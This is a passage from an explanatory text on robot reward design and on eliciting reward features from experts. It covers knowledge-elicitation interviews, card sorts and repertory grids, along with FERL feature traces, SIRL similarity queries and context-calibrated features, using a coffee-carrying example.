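Training can make the numbers more consistent, but perhaps only where a formula already exists. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface that teaches people to score a robot's movements. For example, they learn to give equal rewards for equally large movements towards the target from states equally far from it. The interface shows the ideal reward beside the learner's own, so the researchers must know the ideal in advance, and nobody knows it for the waiter's idea of comfort.

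### Checking a formula with comparisons

Knox and colleagues note that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. The waiter may have no opinion about squared shortfalls, but he can probably choose between P and Q. If he chooses P, the designer can discard the total shortfall and the step count, at least with a threshold of 0.30 m. To separate the two remaining formulas at that threshold, the designer can compare Q with a steady path that stays at 0.25 m for twenty steps. The squared shortfalls add up to 0.05 for the steady path and 0.04 for Q, so Q ranks higher under that formula, but the steady path still ranks higher when judged by the worst shortfall.

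Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Their driving example has four options: a safe trip, a parked car, a crash, and a car that crashes on one trip in ten. The reward ranks five of the six pairs as most people would but places the risky car above the parked one, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

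To test whether the score helps, they asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the same hungry-and-thirsty task. Participants picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and a ranked set of example trajectories. This rose to 93% when they also saw the score, and to 95% when they saw both the score and a plot of the disagreements. The ranking covered only 12 trajectories, and scores based on 12 agreed closely with scores based on 1,200, so an expert might not have to make many comparisons. However, the ranking in the experiment came from the task's known goal, not from a person.

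In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder job: setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them could see the score. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was laborious even with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it. The researchers assumed that the eight features were adequate, so they tested whether the score helped people set weights, not whether it helped them write the features' formulas. A designer could learn from a low score that something is wrong with the waiter's distance feature, but not whether to change the threshold, the shape or the reference point.

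Plots of the reward may help with that. In a workshop reported in *MyoInteract* (2026), two of the 12 participants singled out such plots and adjustable dials as valuable, though this is only their opinion of the tool.

Any check also depends on which scenes the designer thinks to try. He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that looks for scenes likely to expose faults in a written reward. In tests with simulated designers, its scenes led to better rewards than scenes chosen at random or by apparent difficulty. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward caused the car to crash.

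In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a way to handle undetected faults. Designers usually write a reward with particular scenes in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence of what they want in those scenes, and act cautiously where other rewards would explain that evidence equally well. The same idea could apply to a single feature. If the designer only considered cups at desk height, a robot carrying one high over the keyboard could treat both straight-line and horizontal distance as possible meanings of "distance", and choose a path acceptable under both.

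## Asking experts which features matter

Comparing paths P and Q can help a designer choose a formula for the distance to the laptop, but only after the waiter has mentioned the laptop. The designer has to ask what else the waiter cares about. "What matters when you carry coffee?" is a poor question because people tend to forget more than half of what they would recognise as relevant. Knowledge engineers, who collected experts' knowledge for expert systems, developed more probing questions, and newer methods let a program choose what to ask. The methods differ most in whether the expert can name something that isn't already on the designer's list.

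### Interviews and thinking aloud

In a structured interview, the interviewer plans the questions and keeps to them. In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt suggests asking the expert for a ten-minute outline of the task, then testing each statement with a few standard questions. The interviewer uses "Why would you do that?" to get a reason, "Is that always the case?" to find exceptions, and a "what if" question to ask about a change in one of the conditions.

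In one of his examples, a geologist mentions looking at the size of a rock's grains. When the interviewer asks why, the geologist explains that coarse grains form when rock cools slowly deep underground, and fine grains when it cools quickly near the surface. The interviewer then asks about alternatives, and the geologist mentions glassy rocks, which cooled too fast to have any visible structure. From these two questions, the interviewer learns why grain size matters and that it can be treated as a scale from glassy to coarse. Similar questions might work with the waiter. If he says that he keeps the cup level, the designer can ask what he would do if it were only half full. He may reply that he would walk faster, which suggests a feature for how full the cup is.

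The critical decision method is an interview about one incident that the expert remembers, such as the last time the waiter spilled coffee on a customer. The interviewer goes back over the incident to establish the order of events, then what the expert noticed at each point, and finally what could have gone differently. This typically takes about two hours. One of Shadbolt's sample questions is how a novice might have behaved, which prompts the expert to mention common sense he would otherwise leave out.

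Interviews miss whatever the expert cannot put into words, and Shadbolt warns that experts often make a valid decision and then give a spurious reason for it. Thinking aloud may help, since the expert describes the task while doing it. Knowledge engineers record these descriptions and call the analysis of them protocol analysis. But talking can interfere with the skill. Drivers get worse when they monitor everything they do, and a waiter who has to describe how he moves his wrist might well spill more coffee. A second waiter could describe the movements instead, or the first could comment on a video afterwards, but either might give the wrong reason for a movement.

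### Laddering, card sorting and twenty questions

Shadbolt calls interviews and thinking aloud "natural" techniques because experts often explain or demonstrate their work. He calls a technique "contrived" if it gives the expert an unfamiliar task.

Laddering starts from a single item. The interviewer moves down by asking for examples of it, across by asking for alternatives, and up by asking what several items have in common. The waiter might start with the laptop, name the phone and a stack of papers as alternatives, describe all three as "things that coffee would ruin", and then add the sleeve as another example. These questions address both causes of forgotten objectives that Bond and colleagues identified, too narrow a range and too little detail. Moving up can also shorten the list of features. A single feature for the distance to the nearest thing that coffee would ruin could replace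 separate features for the laptop, the phone and the papers, provided the waiter cares about them equally.

In card sorting, the designer writes the name of an object, a task or a path on each card. The expert sorts the cards into piles, names the piles, and then sorts the same cards again by a different criterion. *Making Sense of Card Sorting* (2005) distinguishes open sorts, in which the participant chooses the criteria, from closed sorts, in which the researcher usually supplies them. A closed sort therefore cannot produce a criterion the designer hadn't thought of. When participants run out of ideas, *Using repeated single criterion card sorting* (2025) recommends picking two cards at random and asking for another way they differ.

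Each criterion is almost a feature already, since it assigns every card to a category. Shadbolt gives the results for a geologist who sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine, quartz, silica and density. Together, the seven criteria distinguish all the rocks except dunite, lherzolite and peridotite, which are in the same pile every time. If these criteria were the reward features, no weights could express a preference among those three rocks.

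The criteria also overlap, since every fine-grained rock is in the pile for rocks that formed at the surface. The categories are not completely reliable either, because dacite is fine-grained in this card sort but medium-grained in Shadbolt's laddering example.

Another contrived technique, twenty questions, has the expert question the interviewer. In Shadbolt's example, a specialist in lighting for factory inspections has to recommend lights for a job that only the interviewer knows about. The specialist asks about the object's size, the number of surfaces, the kind of fault and the colour of the wood. If the waiter had to plan a route across a desk he couldn't see, he might ask how full the cup was and whether anyone was sitting there, and each question would suggest a feature. The designer doesn't need a list, but does need to know enough about the task to answer.

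### A repertory grid for cup paths

In *Laddering*, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues trace laddering back to the repertory grid, in which the expert compares examples three at a time. The interviewer asks how two of the three are alike and different from the third. The answer provides the two ends of a scale, and the expert then rates every example on it.

Suppose the designer adds a path D, which is 1.6 metres long, keeps the cup level and passes between the laptop and the person at the desk. B and D both score 0, 0 and 1.6 on the original three features, so they get the same reward whatever the weights are. The designer shows the waiter B, C and D, and the waiter says that B and C leave the person some room while D crowds her. The waiter then rates all four paths on a scale from leaving room to crowding, and the designer repeats this with other sets of three.

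| Paths compared | Scale, from 1 to 5 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Goes around the laptop (1) to goes over it (5) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, D | Keeps the cup level (1) to tilts it (5) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B, C, D | Leaves her room (1) to crowds her (5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The scales for the laptop and for tilt match features already on the list. The scale for room is new, but it isn't yet a feature because it covers only four paths. The designer has to find a function that agrees with the waiter's ratings and also works for other paths. Suppose the cup's closest approach to her sleeve is 0.30 m on A, 0.45 m on B, 0.40 m on C and 0.05 m on D. Closer paths have worse ratings, except that B and C tie. Time spent within 0.20 m of her sleeve would be zero for A, B and C, so it couldn't explain why the waiter rates A slightly worse than the other two. Closest approach is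 the better candidate, but the designer should test it on new paths because four ratings are little evidence.

The grid produced this feature only because the designer had included a path that passed close to her, which gave the waiter a reason to mention her. Including more paths makes it less likely that a feature is missed, but it also adds comparisons. Four paths can form four sets of three, and ten can form 120, so the designer soon has to choose which sets to show. The ratings can also reveal redundancy, because two scales with nearly the same ratings on every path may describe one concern in different words.

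### What the trials found

*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews trials that Nottingham University and its partners ran in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the main design, each participant gave a structured interview or thought aloud, then did laddering or a card sort. The researchers used this design with 32 geology students on igneous rocks, 32 geography students on glacial features, eight archaeologists on flint tools and eight on pottery.

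They rewrote everything the participants had said as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". They measured efficiency as the number of conditions in the rules per minute spent on the session and the rewriting.

Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, found thinking aloud the least efficient of the four techniques in the trial with archaeologists, despite its common use. It eventually yielded a great deal of knowledge, though, some of which was hard to get by other means. Laddering and card sorting performed well and tended to produce knowledge that complemented what came from interviews and thinking aloud. A designer with time for two sessions would benefit from combining a natural technique, such as an interview, with a contrived one, such as card sorting.

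The measure favours techniques that produce organised results, because a card sort needs little rewriting while a recording of someone talking needs a lot. That gap may be smaller now that software can transcribe speech. The measure also leaves out preparation, such as making the cards, and counts conditions regardless of their quality. With eight archaeologists per subject split among four combinations of techniques, each combination would have had only about two people per subject, and some of the patterns differed between flint and pottery.

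The geology students' knowledge was not rare, so the researchers could compare it with a complete reference set. Individual students covered only about 30% of the set, but the group covered it well. The students made very few mistakes when identifying rocks aloud, so they evidently knew more than they revealed. The Seagate Software executives also produced a much fuller list together than they did individually.

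Experts are poor judges of these techniques. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, used a structured interview, twenty questions and a card sort to elicit knowledge of industrial lighting. Shadbolt cites the study as evidence that an expert's opinion of a technique does not indicate its value, and adds that experts may feel they are doing badly at contrived tasks that yield as much as an interview. The medium used for sorting seems to matter less. Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues, in *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, found no significant differences between the types of knowledge people gave when they sorted items, cards or labels on a computer.

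In a further study, Burton and colleagues used elicitation on people who knew nothing about the subject, and they produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. Someone who has never carried a tray might therefore give the designer a list of features that looks as good as the waiter's. Because a plausible list may not contain expert knowledge, the designer has to test whether its features help a learner predict the waiter's choices.

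None of these trials included such a test. Most were about identifying or diagnosing things, which requires properties that tell things apart, whereas a reward requires properties that someone cares about. The waiter sorting cup paths might mention whether the arm sets off to the left or right, which distinguishes the paths but may not matter to anyone. The designer can usually leave such a feature on the list and learn its weight from the demonstrations.

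### Asking about the cases a model gets wrong

A designer who already has a feature list and some demonstrations can save the expert's time by asking only about cases the model fails to explain. For example, if the person at the desk consistently takes B over D, the original three features cannot explain why.

The designer can then ask her why she took B instead of D. The two paths are the same on every listed feature, so to answer truthfully she has to mention something that isn't on the list. If asked why she took B instead of A, she would probably mention the laptop, which is already on the list.

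*Coactive Critiquing* describes a method for recommendation and decision support in which users' critiques add features during learning. It gives an upper bound on the average regret, which is the loss from recommending something other than the best option. Most other programs that ask about features can only ask about those on a fixed list. But even with this method, a critique has to become a function before a learner can use it. For example, a robot arm can't use the critique "too close to me" if it has no measurement of where the person is.

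### Learning what one person means by "safe"

People may also care about the same quality but mean different things by it. A driver with a young family may call a car safe because of its airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean its brakes and roll bars. A dealer's catalogue can list all of these parts, but a single safety column would not suit both buyers.

Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, treat safety as a private concept c that each user defines in terms of catalogue features. In their model, an option x is worth

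u(x; c) = r(x) + p · c(x)

where r(x) is the known value of its catalogue features, c(x) is 1 if the user considers it safe and 0 otherwise, and p is a known bonus for safety. The program asks membership questions, such as whether the user considers a particular car safe, and rules out every definition that conflicts with the answers. For each option, it then works out the largest regret under the definitions that remain:

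MR(x) = max over c of [max over x′ of u(x′; c) − u(x; c)]

It recommends the option with the smallest such value.

In the cup example, suppose the waiter's reward falls by 1 for each metre travelled and rises by 1 if the path is safe. "Safe" may mean that the cup stays clear of the laptop, that it stays level, or both. The table gives each path's regret under each definition.

| Path | Clear of the laptop | Level | Both | Largest regret |
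|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The program first recommends A and asks the waiter whether A is safe. If he says yes, "safe" can only mean level, and A is the best path. If he says no, the program rules out that definition, and the largest regrets become 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C. It then recommends B. If the designer accepts a regret of up to 0.1, the program can stop without finding out whether the waiter would call a tilted cup safe.

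The program asks the user whether an option fits the concept, choosing either the option it currently recommends or the rival that would cause the most regret. Boutilier and colleagues compared this strategy with halving, which tries to learn the concept's whole definition. Halving asks about random options until the user accepts one, then changes one property at a time to see which properties matter.

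They tested both strategies on simulated users and products with 30 yes-or-no properties. When the bonus was 5% of the maximum reward, asking about the current recommendation and its rival took about five questions to reduce regret by a set amount, while halving took nearly 30. When the bonus was 50%, asking about the recommendation and its rival took about 25 questions and halving took over 60. The advantage over halving was smaller when more combinations of properties were possible, because the exact definition then mattered more.

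A single example of something the user considers safe can save many questions. In one test, it reduced the initial largest regret from over 35 to 15. Halving then brought the regret down to zero in ten questions, whereas without the example it was still about 5 after 100. The designer should therefore begin by asking the waiter to show one path he considers safe.

Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, drop the assumption that the program knows how much the user values safety and everything else. Their program can also ask the user to compare two options, and the answer may reveal something about both the user's concept of safety and the user's values. If each metre still lowers utility by 1 and the waiter prefers B to A, B must be safe and A unsafe, because only a safety bonus of more than 0.6 could make up for the extra 0.6 metres.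 In their tests, the best strategy was to ask for a comparison when uncertainty about values contributed more to the regret, and to ask a membership question when uncertainty about the concept did.

In a test with about 2,100 possible products, this strategy halved the largest regret in about 12 questions. The actual loss from the recommendations fell faster, to roughly 2% of its initial level after about ten questions, and the program found the best product after about 30 questions on average. These users were also simulated, and Boutilier and colleagues note that the strategies still need testing with real ones. A real waiter might call the same path safe in the morning and risky during the lunch rush.

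The methods also work only if the catalogue features can express the concept, which excludes many visual and aesthetic judgements. Both sets of tests used only concepts that were lists of properties an option had to have or lack. If the waiter's idea of safety includes leaving the person some room, but the catalogue covers only the laptop and tilt, he will call B safe and D unsafe even though their entries are identical. No definition based on those entries fits both answers, so the designer can tell that a feature may be missing but not which one.

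### Asking which listed feature mattered

Robots that learn rewards often ask people to compare two paths, and a follow-up question about features can make the answer more informative. Suppose a person chooses A over C. She may dislike C's three seconds of tilt, or she may only want a short path, since A is half a metre shorter. If the robot asks which feature counted most in A's favour and she says tilt, then avoiding three seconds of tilt must matter more to her than saving half a metre. Her weight on a second of tilt must therefore be more than one sixth of her weight on a metre, so she cannot care only about distance.

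The robot should treat such an answer as evidence of which feature contributed most to that choice, not of which feature has the largest weight. In the choice between A and B, she would name the laptop because it accounts for a difference of 4 in reward, while the distance accounts for only 0.6. But a second above the laptop and a metre of travel have the same weight, −1. The robot should also allow for people misreporting their reasons.

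A question of this kind assumes that the relevant feature is already on the list. If the robot asks why she preferred B to D and offers only laptop, tilt and distance, every answer it can accept is wrong. Adding "something else" to the options would at least reveal that a feature is missing. A fixed list can still remind people of concerns they would recognise but not recall. A later section describes how a robot can direct its questions at listed features about which the demonstrations provide little information.

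### Advice about states and actions

An expert can also guide IRL without naming any features. In the method by Kunapuli and colleagues, the expert says which actions or states are preferable to others, or which states should have higher immediate rewards. For a preferred state s and a state s′ to avoid, the advice becomes a constraint on their long-run values:

V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ζ + δ

The expert can make the advice stricter by increasing δ. The learner balances maximising the extra margin ζ against fitting the demonstrations and keeping the rewards small, so neither the advice nor the demonstrations have to be perfect.

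Kunapuli and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with imperfect demonstrations. In one, an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid with four pits. With demonstrations alone, it reached the goal at most half the time. It learned to act optimally from few demonstrations when it also had two pieces of advice: that the goal was the best state and that the pits were worse than the rest. Advice about states worked better than advice about actions in every task except driving. State advice also took fewer statements. The sailing task used three pieces of advice about states and 23 about actions, although a single piece of state advice can cover many states.

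Advice can also cover situations that the demonstrations leave out. For example, a demonstrator who always avoids a pit never shows the learner what is wrong with it. In the pit and driving tasks, Kunapuli and colleagues gave agents advice about actions in states that the demonstrator had not visited. These agents performed significantly better than agents that guessed at random what the demonstrator would have done there. However, random guessing is a weak baseline, and the researchers wrote the advice themselves. Incorrect advice also did more damage than missing advice.

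This kind of advice ranks states that the learner can already tell apart, so it cannot add anything to the description of those states. The waiter could advise the robot arm to avoid the part of the desk beside the person's sleeve. If the state doesn't record where the person's arm is, the advice will be wrong as soon as she moves it.

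## Teaching a feature by showing it

A feature that measures closeness to the person's sleeve would still work when she moved her arm, whereas advice to avoid one part of the desk would not. Normally the designer would have to write this feature as a formula. Instead, the waiter could move the robot's arm by hand to show which positions are too close and which are far enough, and a neural network could learn the function from his movements.

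### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a method, called FERL. The person provides feature traces, which are sequences of states in which one feature falls steadily from high to low. To teach closeness to the laptop, the waiter holds the cup directly above it and moves the arm outwards until he is comfortable with the distance. He repeats the movement in other directions and from other heights.

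In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) prefer traces to ratings of individual states because a trace only requires the waiter to put states in the right order.

FERL assumes that the feature never rises along a trace, and that every trace starts at the feature's maximum value and ends at its minimum. If that is impractical, the person can give a percentage for the start or the end, such as 50% for a trace that begins where the feature is at half strength.

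The assumption about endpoints lets the teacher show several things that are hard to put into words. The waiter doesn't have to say that his comfortable distance is 0.30 m, because he stops there. If he starts one trace just above the keyboard and another 0.40 m higher, both starting points get the same value, which is evidence for horizontal distance and against straight-line distance. He can also make some traces longer than others. One feature in the experiments reflects the idea that people mind a robot arm more in front of them than beside them. Few people could write the formula for an ellipse that captures this, but the teacher can imagine the ellipse and move the arm away from the person to its edge, making the traces straight ahead the longest.

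The waiter's movements do not determine the curve between the endpoints. In the earlier example, adding up the shortfalls favoured path Q, whereas adding up their squares favoured path P. Ranking the points on any trace by shortfall or by squared shortfall gives the same order, so the robot cannot infer from the trace which one the waiter means. The network's training determines the curve instead, so the designer still has reason to ask the waiter to choose between P and Q.

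### From traces to a function

In a trace of ten states, each state should have a higher value than every state after it, which gives 45 ordered pairs per trace and 450 from ten traces. Pairing the traces' endpoints adds 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of final states that should have equal values. These totals overstate how much information the data contain, because the nine comparisons between neighbouring states in a trace already imply the other 36. Still, nine comparisons are a lot to get from one movement of the arm.

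A small neural network turns the raw state into the feature's value, φ(s). FERL treats each ordered pair as a noisy judgement, so the person can make some mistakes. The probability that state s ranks above state s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the noisily rational choice rule again, applied to one feature instead of the whole reward. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

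L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers the ordered pairs and the second covers the pairs that should be equal. Suppose the network gives two states the values 2 and 0. If that order is right, P is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it is wrong, the pair adds 2.13. For two states that should be equal, the bracketed expression is smallest, at 1.39, when their values match, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2.

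Equal pairs are so rare that they might have little effect on the network's training. Bobu and colleagues therefore include each one several times and set λ to 10. They also rescale every finished feature to the same range so that the weights on different features are comparable.

### Starting from nothing or filling a gap

The 2021 paper covers only the case where a robot's feature list is incomplete. Suppose the list contains tilt and distance, and the arm starts along path A, straight over the laptop. The person pushes it aside. The robot checks whether its features can explain the push, using a method described in a later section. If they can't, it stops and asks for feature traces. This assumes that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what she was correcting.

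The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It returns to the original push, works out how that push would bend the rest of the path, and changes the new weight in proportion to the resulting change in the feature's total. If the total falls from 4 to 0 and the step size is 0.25, the weight goes from 0 to −1. The robot then plans a new path.

The 2022 paper adds the case where the robot starts with no features. The person teaches each feature with its own traces, instead of writing it as a function, and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. Maximum entropy IRL estimates the feature weights from those demonstrations.

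### How good the taught features are

Bobu and colleagues taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. They call the teacher an expert, meaning someone who knew how the FERL algorithm worked, not an expert in carrying cups. The table describes five of the features. The sixth was closeness to the laptop again, but tested with the laptop somewhere it had not been during teaching.

| Feature | Where a trace starts | Where it ends |
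|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | High in the air | At the table |
| Tilt of the cup | Cup upside down | Cup upright |
| Closeness to the laptop | Directly above it | 0.3 m to the side |
| Closeness to a person | Right in front of them | At the edge of an ellipse around them |
| Being above or between two objects | Above one object, or in the gap with a percentage | Clear of both |

They compared each learned feature with the teacher's intended function at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height and closeness to the laptop well. The other features needed more, and the feature for two objects had only roughly the right shape even with up to 40 traces.

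The raw state contributed more to that failure than the traces did. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network kept fitting accidental patterns in them. The researchers reduced the description to 27 coordinates and nine numbers for the orientation of the gripper, and trained each feature on only one of these two groups. When the network was given just the nine coordinates that the two-object feature depends on, it also learned that feature's finer structure. An automatic method for choosing between positions and orientation picked the right group about 85% of the time. Someone who knows which measurements are relevant can still help a great deal, as with the methods that generate features from data.

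To find out whether other people could teach features, the researchers recruited 12 participants from their university's community, all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. After practising on one feature, each participant gave ten traces for each of three features: height, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

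The features that participants taught had errors much closer to those from the researchers' own simulated traces than to those of an untrained network. The difference between participants and researchers was not statistically significant, but with only 12 participants this is weak evidence that they taught equally well. Several participants said they knew what traces they wanted to give but found them hard to produce with a mouse. Participants who taught all three features better than average were also more confident, before seeing the results, that the robot had learned correctly. Asking teachers how well they think the robot learned might therefore help a designer judge the learned features.

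The participants were reproducing a function they had been told about, and in the practice round they saw a three-dimensional picture of it first. The study shows that people can convey a known feature by moving an arm. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can also convey a feature they know only implicitly.

### Taught features against a deep network

Bobu and colleagues also compared FERL with a deep network that learned its reward from the raw state and demonstrations. To test the case of one missing feature, they set up three tasks in which the true reward gave equal weight to two features and none to the tilt of the cup. The robot already had the tilt feature and one of the two that mattered, and FERL learned the other from up to ten traces. The deep network also received the two known features and up to ten demonstrations, which the researchers had chosen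 to be as informative as possible. The network had more data, since a demonstration contained 61 states on average and a trace only 31.

FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the network's for every amount of data, and it improved as the number of traces grew. The network's reward did not improve with more data, and it depended heavily on which demonstrations the network received. The researchers also planned paths between 100 pairs of start and end points, and FERL's paths scored better under the true reward.

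One likely reason is that a trace starts in states that demonstrations avoid, such as those with the cup above the laptop. A trace also isolates one concern, whereas a demonstration reflects everything the person cares about.

The other comparison started with an empty feature list. The true reward depended on height alone, on height and the laptop, or on height, the laptop and the person. FERL received ten traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations, while the network received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Teaching three features therefore took 33 recordings for FERL and 30 for the network. FERL's reward was more accurate overall. Its paths were no better when only height mattered, since the network could learn such a simple reward by itself. The difference in the paths was not significant across all three tasks, but it was significant without the easiest one.

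The results were weaker when novices taught the features. With one feature missing, FERL still learned a more accurate reward from the participants' simulated traces than the network did from expert demonstrations on the real arm. When all the features came from participants, FERL had no reliable advantage. Adding one noisy feature to two exact ones evidently harms the learned reward less than making every feature noisy. For now, novices' traces look more promising for adding a missing feature than for building the whole list.

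The test was unfair to FERL because the network had demonstrations from an expert on a real arm, while the participants had to use a mouse. But it also favoured FERL, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features that the teachers knew in advance, so they taught exactly the right ones. In practice, a person might leave out a feature, or care about a combination of features that a weighted sum cannot express. The comparison shows the value of having the right features taught reasonably well, but not that people would have chosen those features themselves.

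### Features that are hard to trace

Some features are awkward to trace because no path leads steadily from their highest value to their lowest, which is why the feature for two objects needed percentages. A rule with a sharp boundary, such as never crossing the edge of the desk, is also awkward to trace, because the feature's value should jump at the boundary instead of falling gradually.

Slowing down near objects is even harder to teach. The waiter would have to demonstrate a wide range of combinations of arm speed and position. The robot's state would also have to include speed, but in these experiments it contains only positions and orientations. Teaching a feature based on the closest approach so far would also require adding information to the state, because that distance can't be calculated from a single position of the cup.

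Bobu and colleagues use comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that a person might not know how to teach it. The waiter can move the cup from too close to far enough, but there is no obvious movement from uncomfortable to comfortable in general. He would have to break comfort down into closeness, speed, noise and so on, and he may not know all the parts.

Tacit skill raises the same difficulty. The head baker in the Matsushita example could no doubt have moved his hands from a plain stretch to a twisting one, but nobody could have asked him to before Tanaka noticed the twist. A person teaching with a trace doesn't need to write a formula, but still has to identify the feature first.

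### Saying which behaviours are alike

People can often tell that two things are alike without being able to say why. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this ability to avoid having to name features. They show someone three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. The idea is that two trajectories will seem alike if they agree on whatever matters to the person, even if they look different.

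Suppose the person at the desk compares B, D and a new path E. All three keep the cup level and go around the laptop, but D passes close to her while B and E give her more space. She picks B and E as the similar pair. The original three features cannot distinguish B from D, so a representation that fits her answer must contain something else. In the repertory grid, the waiter also compares three examples at a time but has to put the difference into words, whereas the person at the desk only has to notice it.

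A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in the experiments. If d is the squared distance between two such lists, an answer that ξ₁ and ξ₂ are alike and ξ₃ is the odd one out contributes

max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₁, ξ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(ξ₁, ξ₂) − d(ξ₂, ξ₃) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once each of the two similar trajectories is closer to the other than to the odd one out by at least α. Training therefore pulls similar trajectories together and pushes different ones apart. Afterwards, the robot learns a person's reward as a function of the six numbers by asking which of two trajectories she prefers.

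Bobu and colleagues tested this on a small grid and on a simulated robot arm, where each trajectory was 2,037 numbers long. Simulated people judged similarity by four features that the learner was not given. On the arm, 100 answers were far too few to be useful. With 1,000 answers, the representation predicted the four features better than any of the alternatives did, and rewards built on it were more accurate. One alternative learned its representation from the same number of ordinary preference questions. It often did worse than a network with random, untrained parameters, probably because it had learned patterns that happened to match its training preferences.

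Ten people, most of them with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each. The researchers trained one representation on the pooled answers, and it was twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the study's two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant also received a scenario with its own preference, such as keeping the arm high because of smoke in the kitchen, and answered 100 preference questions about it. The shared representation predicted these answers better than the untrained network did. It helped about as much when the researchers excluded a participant's own similarity answers from the training, so a new user might benefit from other people's answers.

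The improvement was much smaller than in the simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the angle from which they viewed the arm. Others found it hard to decide when both features changed. In the cup example, A and B both keep the cup level, while B and C both avoid the laptop, so whether B is more like A or more like C depends on how much the person cares about each feature. Her answer may therefore partly reveal her preferences, which undermines the plan to learn a representation that people with different preferences can share.

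FERL gives the designer separate features called "laptop" and "sleeve", which he can plot, correct or delete, whereas SIRL gives him six unnamed numbers, any of which may mix several concerns. If a robot using these numbers starts to avoid the window, he can't simply look for a window feature to remove. But SIRL may capture a concern that nobody has managed to name, which FERL cannot do.

SIRL also needs more input from people, because one answer gives only two inequalities between distances, whereas a trace of 31 states orders all 31. However, spreading a thousand short questions over many people may be easier than finding one person who can give good traces. The researchers also told participants which two features mattered, and they admit that this came close to engineering the representation they hoped to find. It is not yet known whether people's similarity judgements would reveal a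 feature that no one had mentioned.

### Teaching how context changes a feature

A robot's feature for closeness to the laptop may also need to depend on the situation, such as how full the cup is. A weighted sum of separate closeness and fullness features cannot express this, because a fuller cup changes the reward by the same amount at every distance. The designer could multiply the two features, but that fixes exactly how the required distance depends on fullness, which is another formula the waiter would have to get right.

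Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose using comparisons to learn how a feature depends on context. They start with a known feature, φ(s), and train a network to turn it into a calibrated feature, φ′(φ(s), s). The network receives the whole state as well as φ(s), so nobody has to specify which part of the state provides the relevant context.

The person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop, or that the two are equal. If the robot's cup is equally far from the laptop in both states but empty in only one, she will probably choose that one. If the cup is empty in both, she may call a near position and a far one equal, which teaches the network that distance doesn't matter when the cup is empty. The training loss is much like FERL's, but gives extra weight to the pairs that should be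 equal.

The reward is then a weighted sum of the calibrated features. The weights represent how much the person cares about keeping coffee away from electronics compared with, for example, keeping the arm away from a hot stove. Those priorities can stay the same while the contents of the cup and the temperature of the stove change. A robot can also reuse the calibrated laptop feature for someone with different priorities.

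The researchers tested the method with simulated people in three table-top worlds, where a robot carried a block, a cup or a utensil. It used 100 contextual questions for each affected feature. The rival methods used the same number of questions about preferences for several practice tasks, and learned a shared representation from the answers. Each method then learned new rewards from a handful of preference questions. The table compares how often the method's rewards and those of the best rival ranked two states correctly, which guessing would do half the time.

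| World | Features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 questions | Best rival, 5 questions | Calibrated, 10 questions | Best rival, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Distance from stove | 80% | 65% | 84% | 70% |
| Block | All three | 81% | 74% | 85% | 77% |
| Cup | Distance from laptop | 81% | 69% | 84% | 73% |
| Cup | All three | 81% | 71% | 82% | 73% |
| Utensil | Distance from person | 83% | 69% | 85% | 76% |
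| Utensil | All three | 79% | 75% | 82% | 78% |

The advantage is largest when context affects only one feature. In those tests, the researchers told their method which feature it was, so it could use all 100 questions on that feature. They consider this realistic because people can usually say which feature depends on context. The five or ten questions are in addition to the 100 or 300 that the method used earlier, so someone who wants a robot to do one task would save few questions, but could save considerably more over many tasks.

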